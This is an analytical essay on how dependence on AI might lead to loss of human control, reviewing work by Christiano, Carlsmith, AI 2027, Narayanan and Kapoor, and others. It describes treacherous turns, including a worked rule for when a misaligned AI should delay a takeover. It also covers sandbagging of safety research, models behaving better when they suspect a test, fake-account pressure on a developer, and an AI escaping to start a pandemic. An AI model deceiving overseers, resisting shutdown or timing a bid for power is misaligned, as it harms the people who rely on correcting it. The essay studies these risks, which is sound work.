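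The claim rests mostly on how official documents classify the risk. Stix and colleagues combine the *International AI Safety Report*, which lists loss of control under malfunctions, with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code states that the risk "may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values", which leaves room for other causes. It also defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A hospital that depends on its AI too heavily to switch it off safely has arguably lost part of that ability, even if the AI has not malfunctioned.

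Other definitions exclude this possibility. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the term "loss of control" to cases where an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent or reverse the results. Under that definition, a system that stays within its constraints cannot be out of control, however much people depend on it. The definition therefore cannot settle whether obedient AI systems could leave people powerless.

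Stix and colleagues also selected their evidence in a way that favours disasters with an identifiable failure. They reviewed 130 works, including those by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 for which they could estimate the economic damage. In eight of these, the harm was severe but people could eventually contain it, and the other four ended in human extinction. In one of the eight, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports can barely operate. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

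Economic damage is a reasonable measure for a blackout or a pandemic, but it would miss the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the economy keeps growing throughout. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope because it is so uncertain, and list how to measure it as a question for future research. Their model may well be right about the disasters they selected, but it is not evidence that gradual disempowerment cannot happen.

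### Failures from which society cannot recover

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar order of events in his 2019 *What failure looks like*. He explains more fully than the Playbook does why dependence matters. In his account, dependence can leave society unable to recover from a failure.

Christiano assumes that people have not found a reliable way to make AI systems try to do what their makers intend. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, because a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well in training. He does not know how often this would happen. In his story, such systems spread through the economy by being useful, and occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or an automated police force might seize resources to avoid being shut down.

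People recover from these early failures and keep using AI, partly because the overall risk is hard to judge and expensive to reduce. Their success in dealing promptly with every small failure may even mislead them, because they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them what a large one would be like.

Eventually so much depends on AI that society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure and suggests it would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Suppose a flood cuts several power lines. The AI running the grid has never seen this pattern and shuts down the wrong substations. With depots closed and phones down, delivery systems send medicines to the wrong places, and hospital systems plan for supplies that never arrive. Each failure makes conditions less familiar for the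 next system. Frightened people also make mistakes, and Christiano doubts they could cope unaided unless society had already made a large and expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

Ordinary brittleness could cause much of this, but misalignment makes recovery harder. After a normal accident, people can clear up and rebuild. In Christiano's scenario, powerful influence-seeking systems are still running afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them. These systems also have a reason to stop cooperating once society can no longer recover, because they then gain more from holding influence after the catastrophe than from obeying. Society's vulnerability is therefore partly a cause of the misbehaviour that triggers the catastrophe.

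Under the safety reports' definition, a malfunction alone does not always cause a loss of control. If the hospital's AI crashes, patients may die because nobody can take over, but the AI has stopped, so it is not operating outside anyone's control. A malfunction would meet the definition only if it left systems running in a way that people could not correct, or could correct only by accepting extreme losses. Automated trading systems that kept reacting to one another's errors might meet it. The hospital crash would be a disaster caused by dependence, which could be just as deadly, but the hospital would need a replacement for the AI rather than a way to stop it.

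Christiano also describes a version with no visible catastrophe. Military commanders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Their response goes through the same automated institutions and fails too. Dependence matters here because the commanders have no other forces to send.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, Christiano described the same two obstacles to shutdown as Kolt. If people wanted to take work back from something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from trying. The second obstacle exists only if the workers are unwilling to give up the work, and he expected that most workers in such an economy would be unwilling.

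Christiano nevertheless makes a weaker claim than the Playbook. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that he was listing factors that make the risk worse, and that some risk would remain even if almost any one of them were absent. If dependence works in this way, reducing it would lower the risk without removing it.

### Carlsmith's global vulnerability conditions

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a global vulnerability condition that does not mention dependence. The condition holds when humanity keeps its power only because people actively restrict what AI systems can do, because the systems choose not to seek power, or both. If people relaxed their restrictions and the systems had the wrong motivations, humanity could permanently lose its power.

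Carlsmith calls the two kinds of protection option control and motivation control, and compares them with how societies prevent crime. Locking a shop's till is option control, and teaching children that stealing is wrong is motivation control. Most people are honest through some mixture of the two, and few could be trusted with unlimited power. One AI company might believe that its security would stop a model from copying itself to outside computers. Another might know that its model could escape and rely on the model's motives to keep it from trying. Both companies are vulnerable, but the first has not accepted that its safety also depends on the model's motives.

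In Carlsmith's framework, misalignment leads to a bid for power less automatically than it does in the Playbook. An AI system compares its best option for gaining power with its best option within the rules. It may choose to stay within the rules because it dislikes what gaining power would require, expects to lose much if caught, or already gets most of what it wants. An employee who could hack the company's payment system may decide against it for similar reasons. People could therefore be vulnerable to a misaligned system for years without it ever acting. How easy success would be matters a great deal, because a system that is almost certain to win can ignore the consequences of failure.

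Carlsmith also asks how many systems would have to turn against people. A single failure would be enough if one AI could take over alone. Otherwise, several would have to act, whether in cooperation or separately. For example, one company's AI might go rogue, and a rival company's AI might then do the same when people ask it for help. Separate failures would have to happen close together, or people could deal with the first before the next began. Copies of the same model are more likely to fail together, since they share whatever faults their training produced.

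Vulnerability does not always come from dependence, since one superintelligent system with an overwhelming advantage would create a global vulnerability condition even if people hardly used it. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent a single AI from becoming so dominant, mainly because other powerful AI systems could monitor it and improve security against it. But people would then depend on those systems for their safety. If those systems colluded with the AI they were monitoring, or stopped obeying, there might be no people able to take over their work.

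Like Stix and colleagues, Carlsmith expects AI development to lead to global vulnerability by default. He treats the difficulty of then avoiding disempowerment as a separate question, so he does not conclude that most vulnerable societies will lose control.

### Access, empowerment and dependence

In a 2026 article published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Jess Whittlestone and H. Hobbs offer a framework with three conditions, which Gruetzemacher summarises as misalignment, incorrigibility and empowerment. In AI safety, an incorrigible system is usually one that resists correction or shutdown. Empowerment seems to mean that the system has the capability and access to do serious harm, which is close to a state of vulnerability.

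Incorrigibility is a useful addition to the Playbook's model. Suppose the hospital's AI has learned to discharge patients as fast as possible, although its makers wanted it to discharge them once they were well. It is misaligned and has enough access to harm thousands of people. If it accepts a new goal as soon as engineers notice the problem, the hospital has suffered a serious failure but has not lost control of the AI.

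But dependence can have the same effect as incorrigibility. If correcting the system meant taking it offline for a month of tests, and the hospital could not work without it for even a day, the managers would keep postponing the correction even if the AI did not resist it. A framework based only on whether the AI resists would still classify this system as safe to correct.

An AI system's permissions also don't measure how much people depend on it. A software company might give a new AI agent full access to all its servers for a week's trial while its engineers carry on working as before. The agent could delete everything if it went wrong, but the company would barely depend on it and could cancel the trial without losing any work it relied on. Conversely, the hospital's AI might have permission only to display recommendations on a screen, but if no doctor could treat patients without those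 recommendations, the hospital would depend on it completely.

Dependence and access often grow together, because people usually give a system more access so that it can do more of their work. Dependence then makes it disruptive to withdraw that access. In the Playbook's terms, dependence helps keep a state of vulnerability in place and increases persistence, the difficulty of interrupting harm once it has begun.

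Dependence is therefore not strictly necessary for vulnerability. If the trial agent had had access to a weapons laboratory instead of ordinary servers, a single week might have been enough for a catastrophe. The Playbook's causal order is more accurate as a claim about access than about dependence, though dependence is one of the main reasons people grant access and fail to take it back.

### Whether vulnerability usually ends in loss of control

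Stix and colleagues speculate that most pathways from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control. They argue that society avoids this outcome only if neither misalignment nor pure malfunction ever triggers it, and that even if researchers solve alignment, nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never malfunction. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice" because each change in a system's capabilities, job or permissions alters the risk.

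"Most pathways" refers to the number of branches in a diagram, not their probability. In the diagram, loss of control never happens, happens immediately or happens later, so two of the three outcomes are bad. The same three branches could describe whether a pedestrian gets hit by a car, even though most walks end safely. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely each branch is, and the argument from repeated dice rolls depends on those likelihoods.

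Let *p*₁ be the chance of a trigger in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year if none has happened before, and so on. The chance of at least one trigger in *N* years is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*.

The table starts each case at 1% a year. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one.

| How the yearly chance changes | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | If vulnerability never ends |
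|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Certain |
| Falls to 1/2 of 1% in year 2, 1/3 of 1% in year 3, and so on | 2.9% | 5.1% | Certain |
| Halves every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

With a constant 1% chance each year, a trigger would more likely than not occur within a century. If the chance halves every year, the total chance never exceeds about 2%, because 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on adds up to 2%. A trigger is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. The middle row meets that condition, but the total chance would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%, so a claim that something will "eventually" happen can be true and have no practical importance.

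It is unclear which row is closest to reality. Engineers learn from failures, so each system may become safer, but people may also deploy more systems. If each system's risk halves every year while the number of systems doubles, the total yearly risk stays at about 1%, and the risk over a century is again about 63%. Faults may also persist from one generation to the next. In its 2026 threat map for AI research, Apollo Research considers misaligned systems that help build their successors and pass on their misalignment. Christiano's point about missing warnings also applies, since engineers cannot learn from medium-sized failures that never happen.

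The length of the exposure matters as much as the yearly chance. If society faced a constant 1% chance each year but stopped being vulnerable after 20 years, the total would be 18%, compared with 63% over 100 years. It could end the exposure by withdrawing permissions, building fallbacks or keeping the most capable systems out of critical work. Dependence affects the calculation most clearly by making each of these steps harder, which tends to prolong the exposure.

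The argument also needs a stricter definition of a trigger. Some malfunction is practically certain in any complex system, but most are as minor as the wrong answer about a rare string of letters. A trigger must be serious enough to cause loss of control and must get past the safeguards. If a serious malfunction had a 1% chance of occurring each year and safeguards stopped nine out of ten, the chance of loss of control over a century would be about 10%. Apollo Research allows for this with what it calls suspended loss of control, in which a society remains vulnerable but safeguards or luck have so far prevented disaster. That possibility makes the claim about most pathways weaker than it sounds.

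Stix and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. They argue that since nobody can prove that a vulnerable society is safe, people should assume that it is not. This is a good reason to prepare for loss of control, as a household might insure against a fire that will probably never happen, but it does not make loss of control likely. The Playbook gives good reasons to think that a long period of vulnerability would be dangerous, but its conclusion that loss of control would probably follow depends on numbers that nobody has.

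### The objection from safety engineering

Engineers who study accidents also object that disasters seldom follow a fixed chain from a precondition to a trigger. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Their method comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits.

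The method represents a system as a control loop, much like the one in Chin and colleagues' account of control. At the hospital, the director is the controller, error reports are the sensors, and the off switch is one of the actuators, which the director uses to act on the system. The loop can fail if the director does not act when needed, acts when not needed, acts too early or too late, or keeps a measure in place for too long or too short a time.

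Barrett and colleagues stress that this can happen while every component works as intended. Suppose the hospital's error reports record only the mistakes that staff notice. As doctors check fewer doses, they notice fewer mistakes, so the reports show fewer errors and the director cuts the time set aside for checking. Then the town's population ages, and the standard doses become too strong for many patients. Patients come to harm even though the AI and the reports work as designed and the director responds sensibly to the figures.

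One could preserve the Playbook's model by saying that the AI misbehaved, because its makers would not have accepted overdoses for elderly patients. But that describes the harm as a malfunction only after the fact, and it draws attention to the AI when the hospital could have prevented the harm by counting errors properly.

Barrett and colleagues list cases in which controllers know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to. They may need the revenue, fear the disruption, face pressure from investors, or have staked their reputations on the project. Here dependence is a failure inside the control loop, and it may come before, during or after the AI's misbehaviour. A controller's mistake can also lead to dependence, when the controller overestimates an AI system's abilities and comes to rely on it for work it cannot do.

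They also describe organisations that relax their safeguards after a quiet period because they mistake good luck for proof that the safeguards were unnecessary. This matters for the trigger calculation, which assumed that the yearly chance changes in a regular way. If a government halves its inspections because ten years have passed without an accident, the chance of a trigger in the eleventh year rises.

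Barrett and colleagues disagree with the Playbook less than it first appears. They accept that control systems often accumulate weaknesses until some event sets off a failure, and that this is frequently only a matter of time. Following Leveson, they object to concentrating on the event. If the hospital corrects only the misplaced decimal point, it will be just as helpless against the next error. Stix and colleagues would partly agree, since they also want society to avoid the state of vulnerability.

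The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with Leveson's book, goes further and argues that disasters never have a single root cause. It describes loss of control as a process in which one breach makes the next more likely. AI differs from most hazards because it can affect the people and institutions that are supposed to control it. It could falsify the logs its operators read, help companies lobby a regulator, or mislead the public. Control can also weaken without any misbehaviour. When a company replaces most of its researchers with AI, it has fewer people to notice and report problems. If a system later sabotages the company's work, the sabotage is harder to detect, and the company may give the system more access. Dependence and misbehaviour could thus increase each other, and it would be arbitrary to call one the precondition and the other the trigger.

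This describes well how control might decay, but it is less useful for prediction. Almost any disaster can look like a failed control loop afterwards, and that does not show how likely it was. Barrett and colleagues work through only the simplest arrangement, in which people supervise a system that includes AI while it is in use. Their example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to search chat messages for bomb threats. They do not try to solve alignment, and they leave open whether the method would work for superintelligent systems. Leveson's approach already covers organisations whose members may deceive their managers, but Barrett and colleagues accept that AI could deceive people much faster and on a larger scale.

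## Misbehaviour that waits for dependence or creates it

A misaligned AI system that understood its situation could wait to misbehave until people depended on it, whereas a software error can occur at any time. While people could still easily replace the system, open misbehaviour would probably lead them to do so, which gives it a reason to behave well until they can't. Its good behaviour would also encourage people to give it more work. Society would still become vulnerable before the disaster, but the misalignment would come before both.

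### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would correct it or shut it down if it openly opposed them. It stops cooperating once it is strong enough to oppose them successfully. Good behaviour while a system is weak is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, since a hostile system would behave well too.

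A misaligned system also has a practical reason to wait. AI needs people to make its chips, repair the buildings that house them, and generate its electricity. A system that got rid of its operators too early would stop running when something important broke.

People tend to become more dependent on AI as AI becomes less dependent on them. Each time AI-controlled robots take over a power station, a misaligned system has less reason to cooperate with people, who may forget how to run the station themselves.

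Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes as a milestone a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she explains that such systems would have to run factories, mines, chip plants and power plants, and repair whatever broke. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her, suggested it could take 50 years or longer, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*. He pointed to the slow progress of robotics and self-driving cars.

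If Lee is right, misaligned systems would need people for decades and might behave well throughout. Researchers would have more time to find the misalignment, but the long record of good behaviour would also give everyone else a reason to stop looking for it.

It might be hard for an AI to hide that it is becoming self-sufficient. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might*, an essay on transformative AI, points out that most people have good hands but still need a long time to learn a manual skill. An AI would likewise have to practise making chips or maintaining a power grid, and people could detect that much more easily than a hidden motive. But they might not see it as a warning, since an electricity company that wants robots to maintain its lines would pay for the practice and celebrate the results.

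The AI might also not need to be fully self-sufficient before acting. A commenter in a forum thread on AI self-preservation argues that it could act without its own chip factories if it were confident that it could obtain them later. It could even delay refuelling power stations, because the remaining fuel would last longer with most other users of electricity gone. Waiting would be risky for the AI, since people might shut it down or launch a different misaligned system.

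A system that cares only about succeeding at a takeover should wait a year if (1 − *r*) × *q*₁ is greater than *q*₀. Here *q*₀ is the chance that a takeover succeeds now, *q*₁ is the chance that it succeeds in a year, and *r* is the chance that people correct or replace the system in the meantime.

Suppose an AI system that wants to take control has a 20% chance of succeeding now and will have a 60% chance next year, when robots run more of the power grid. If people have a 10% chance of replacing the system before then, waiting gives it a 54% chance of success, so it waits. Some years later, its chance has reached 90%, and another year would raise it only to 92%. With the same 10% risk of replacement, waiting would lower its chance to 83%, so it acts. The system stops waiting when further automation would add less to its chance of success than the risk of replacement would take away. If people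 had an 80% chance of replacing it in the first year, waiting would give it only a 12% chance, so it would act at once and probably fail.

These numbers are invented, and few real systems would fit the rule exactly. Carlsmith pointed out that a misaligned system may achieve most of its goals by staying within the rules, in which case it might never misbehave.

### The sequence in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes almost month by month how an AI might wait for people to rely on it. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Agent-4 to succeed at long research tasks. The model ends up pursuing research, influence and its own survival, with no concern for what people want. It still does most of its tasks as instructed, because people would notice if it stopped being useful and retrain it. It also doesn't try to escape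 from the company's computers, because OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design its successor, Agent-5, as long as it appears aligned.

| Date in the scenario | What the AI does | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 secretly sabotages some safety research, and staff find signs of it | Go back to the previous model |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials and judges a coup too risky | Probably "pull the plug" |
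| End of 2028 | Agent-5 directs factories that make a million robots a month | Refuse its recommendations, though they almost never do |
| 2029 | A successor that American and Chinese AI systems designed together replaces them | Very little, since robots would overpower them |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Nothing |

Agent-4's deception only partly succeeds. Researchers discover that adding random noise to copies of the model improves their performance on some safety tasks, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4. By then, Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily work and its cybersecurity, the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. The harm that stopping would do to OpenBrain protects Agent-4 even after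 its deception has begun to fail.

AI 2027 puts people's last plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, about two and a half years before the AI begins killing people. There are few robots at that point, and the AI still needs people for almost all physical work. But officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing access would feel "as disabling as having to work without a laptop" and also like being abandoned by a best friend. People could still switch it off, but they no longer would. In this scenario, they lose control because they come to depend on the AI while it still needs them.

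In the short version of *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI uses the race with China to get itself deployed more widely. It hardly has to manipulate anyone, because people already wanted to deploy it. The same competition would have made them more dependent on an aligned system too, so the misalignment explains why the dependence is fatal more than why it arises.

*AI 2027* is a story, so it can show that the order of events is coherent but not that it is likely. It compares predicting the strategy of such capable systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also has a second ending, in which the company slows down after the same discovery and people stay in control.

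### How the authors have revised their forecasts

The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, which centre on the "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. This comes closer to measuring dependence than usage figures do, as does the refusal of METR's developers to work without AI. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

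In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they don't account for a government or company deciding to slow down.

In their update, the forecasters found the scenario's chapter on mid-2026 less accurate. In the story, China has by then merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority, but the forecasters see no sign that this has happened. This matters because the race with China is OpenBrain's main reason for keeping Agent-4. In a less intense race, a company would lose less by stopping a suspicious model, although real companies also compete with domestic rivals.

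These checks mostly concern how fast AI is improving. The scenario could be right about the speed and wrong about whether a misaligned system would wait, or the reverse.

### Whether firms would adopt systems they cannot control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people would come to depend on a badly misaligned system. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that an AI would have to perform reliably in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth buying.

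Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which was more cautious. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these differences in success. The sample is small, but California's 2026 restrictions on Waymo also fit the pattern of visible misbehaviour limiting adoption.

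They acknowledge that the pattern does not always hold. Market pressure did much less to make social media safe, because it is harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm than to see a car crash. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a large exception because dependence may be most dangerous in armed forces. Cotra describes a later stage in which every country relies wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

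AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the larger argument's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. If it is right about speed, firms would have less time to find a system's faults before relying on it. But more time helps only if the faults eventually show. Testing a robot on small errands will reveal that it steals paperclips, unless it steals only when nobody is judging it.

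Suppose firms consider 100 AI systems. Sixty are sound, 30 are visibly unreliable, and 10 are strategically well behaved, which means they would misbehave if they expected to get away with it. Trials expose 27 of the unreliable systems, and the firms reject them. That leaves 73 systems, of which 10 are strategic, so the strategic share rises from 10% to 13.7%.

The trials have still done a great deal of good, cutting the share of systems with either fault from 40% to 18% without increasing the number of strategic systems. But if the firms fill the 27 vacancies with other systems that passed the same trials, they will have about 14 strategic systems instead of 10. They will also see far fewer failures, which may persuade them to check less and delegate more.

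The result changes if the trials catch some of the strategic systems too.

| Strategic systems caught | Systems remaining | Strategic systems remaining | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 73 | 10 | 13.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 70 | 7 | 10.0% |
| 8 of 10 | 65 | 2 | 3.1% |

Catching three strategic systems is enough to keep their share from rising, because the trials then remove 30% of them and 30% of all systems. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well people can detect deception. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. They note that developers can examine how a system works internally, use other AI to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the system that work even if the deception succeeds. Those who fear a treacherous turn expect a sufficiently capable system to defeat such checks.

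Nobody knows how many real systems are strategic. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle the matter. If no system is strategic, trials make the surviving systems better. The example shows only that nobody can tell sound systems from strategic ones by a record of good behaviour, however long.

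### Models that learn to please their grader

Training can have the same blind spot as a firm's trials. Developers often train models with a grader, an automated process that scores the models' outputs. A model can score well by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

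*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that follows its developers from one that follows its grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given coding work in which they had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the task. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when the leaders prefer finished tasks, while a model that follows the grader should break it more often when the grader rewards them.

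The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader therefore grew during training, and the researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style. These versions had received no safety training, so the results don't show how often the models people use would behave this way.

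A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish these motives, which would lead to different behaviour once people depended on the model. A model that sought approval for its own sake might keep trying to please whoever judged it, but one that sought it only as a means would have no reason to please people who could no longer affect its other goals. A hospital that could not switch off its AI would be close to that position.

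### Models that suspect a test

Testing becomes less informative if models can recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

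In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

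Anthropic looked for the same tendency inside its models. An AI judge reviewed readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety audits and concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company hardly estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, the 43% figure is a reason to trust the audits less, but it doesn't show how misleading they are.

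During an AISI test, the older model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have recognised that they were being evaluated. A company deciding how far to rely on them would want to know which explanation is right.

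There is good evidence that some models adjust their behaviour to what they believe a grader or tester wants. A treacherous turn would require this ability, but it would also require a goal that lasts across many tasks, and restraint in ordinary use as well as in tests.

The Fable experiment is poor evidence of such restraint. A patient system would avoid cheating whenever people might find out, because each discovery makes them less willing to depend on it. Fable 5.2 cheated in a third of attempts when nobody had mentioned a test, which looks more like a habit of chasing scores than a long-term plan. But a system with a long-term plan and enough self-control would not have cheated at all, and would have looked like a success. The idea that any current system is waiting for people to depend on it remains conjecture, and behavioural tests alone may be unable to confirm it or rule it out.

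### Flattery and persuasion

An AI system could also deepen people's reliance on it without aiming to, even if its developers wanted only a helpful assistant. If people enjoy hearing that they are right, and developers train a model partly on people's ratings, the training will reward flattery. Users may then return more often and consult other people less.

Sharma and colleagues' study gives some support to part of this process. Users rated conversations with the potential to disempower them higher than average. But those ratings are not evidence that flattery increases dependence, since someone may enjoy a flattering horoscope every morning and hardly miss it if the app closes down. Flattery creates dependence only if it leads people to give up something they would later need.

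At the hospital, this could happen in a few steps. The AI tends to agree with whatever diagnosis a doctor types in first. The doctors are impressed and rate it highly. The director sees the ratings and ends the weekly meetings where doctors question one another's diagnoses. A year later, the AI is the only source of second opinions, and it is a poor one because it rarely disagrees. Each step is plausible, but the whole chain is conjecture.

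*AI 2027* speculates that flattery could become more deliberate. A model might learn to impress and flatter people because doing so helps it complete its tasks. If training rewards the habit for long enough, the model may come to pursue flattery for its own sake, along with resources and influence, and keep flattering people even when this doesn't help with any task.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that in some tests of AI persuasion, participants lose nothing by being persuaded, and in others they lose little, such as a £20 bonus that they give to charity. Success in such tests is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

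Even if their prediction is correct, people might still become dependent, because relying on a useful AI is usually in a person's interest at the time. An official who takes Agent-5's excellent advice gets better results that week, and so does everyone else who takes it. The story doesn't require extraordinary persuasion either. *AI 2027* says it would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

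A system could also make itself hard to replace through the way it does its work, without winning anyone's affection. In the scenario, Agent-4 explains its research in needlessly confusing ways so that people cannot use its discoveries to control it. It also holds back on research that would lead the company to replace it. Both behaviours make the company more dependent on Agent-4.

Ordinary software can have the same effect for innocent reasons. Suppose the hospital's AI reorganises the patient records into a format that it can search in seconds but no person or rival product can read. It might have done this only because its training rewarded speed, or because it was trying to avoid replacement. The AI becomes equally harder to switch off in both cases. Engineers could fix the first by changing what the training rewards, but a system that was trying to avoid replacement might find another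 way to do so. If the supplier had wanted the format to keep the hospital from changing products, the AI would not have misbehaved towards its developers, even though the hospital would never have agreed to it.

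## The argument that loss of control needs no prior dependence

A misaligned AI system would have little reason to wait for people to depend on it if it could already get what it needed by its own actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a sufficiently capable system could do this. If they are right, a society that had barely started using AI could lose control as completely as one whose hospitals and power grids ran on it.

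### A takeover by the AI's own efforts

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about future superintelligence, not existing systems. As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, their argument starts from how developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until a system performs well, but nobody can tell from the weights how it will behave in a new situation. Training a system to succeed also makes it act as if it wants to succeed, much as a chess engine defends its queen.

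Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to differ from the ones developers intended. Evolution, for example, favoured people who survived and had children, but also left them craving ice cream. They argue that a superintelligent system with strange goals would have little reason to keep people around, and that it would win any conflict with them because it could think thousands of times faster, copy itself within minutes and find strategies nobody could foresee.

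A program on a company's computers would still need a way to affect the world. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how it might begin by paying people to act for it, or by stealing people's secrets to blackmail them. It could then break into the computers that run critical infrastructure, and eventually take control of machinery and robots. As evidence that the first step is possible, Yudkowsky and Soares cite an AI model with an account on X that asked for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its audience's donations.

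The donors did not need the model for anything, so the example supports the claim that an AI can gain resources before anyone depends on it. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could take over, because people gave the model its account and chose to send the money.

The later steps do exploit dependence, but of a kind that existed before AI. If an AI cut off a country's electricity, people would suffer because they rely on electricity, even if the grid had never used AI. Keeping AI out of hospitals and ministries would not remove this weakness.

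The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of its own weights, runs the copy where nobody monitors it, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the virus seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers that people will ask Sable to cure. Sable therefore creates dependence on purpose, after it has escaped. Hundreds of companies have started using Sable by then, but early adopters can usually go back to their previous ways of working.

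### Whether the danger or the dependence would come first

Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it overcomes. Its developers could have protected the weights better, the laboratories could have tightened their security, and cheaper AI models could have checked its messages for signs of malice. Billions of other AI agents might also exist by then, and some might help people resist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side either.

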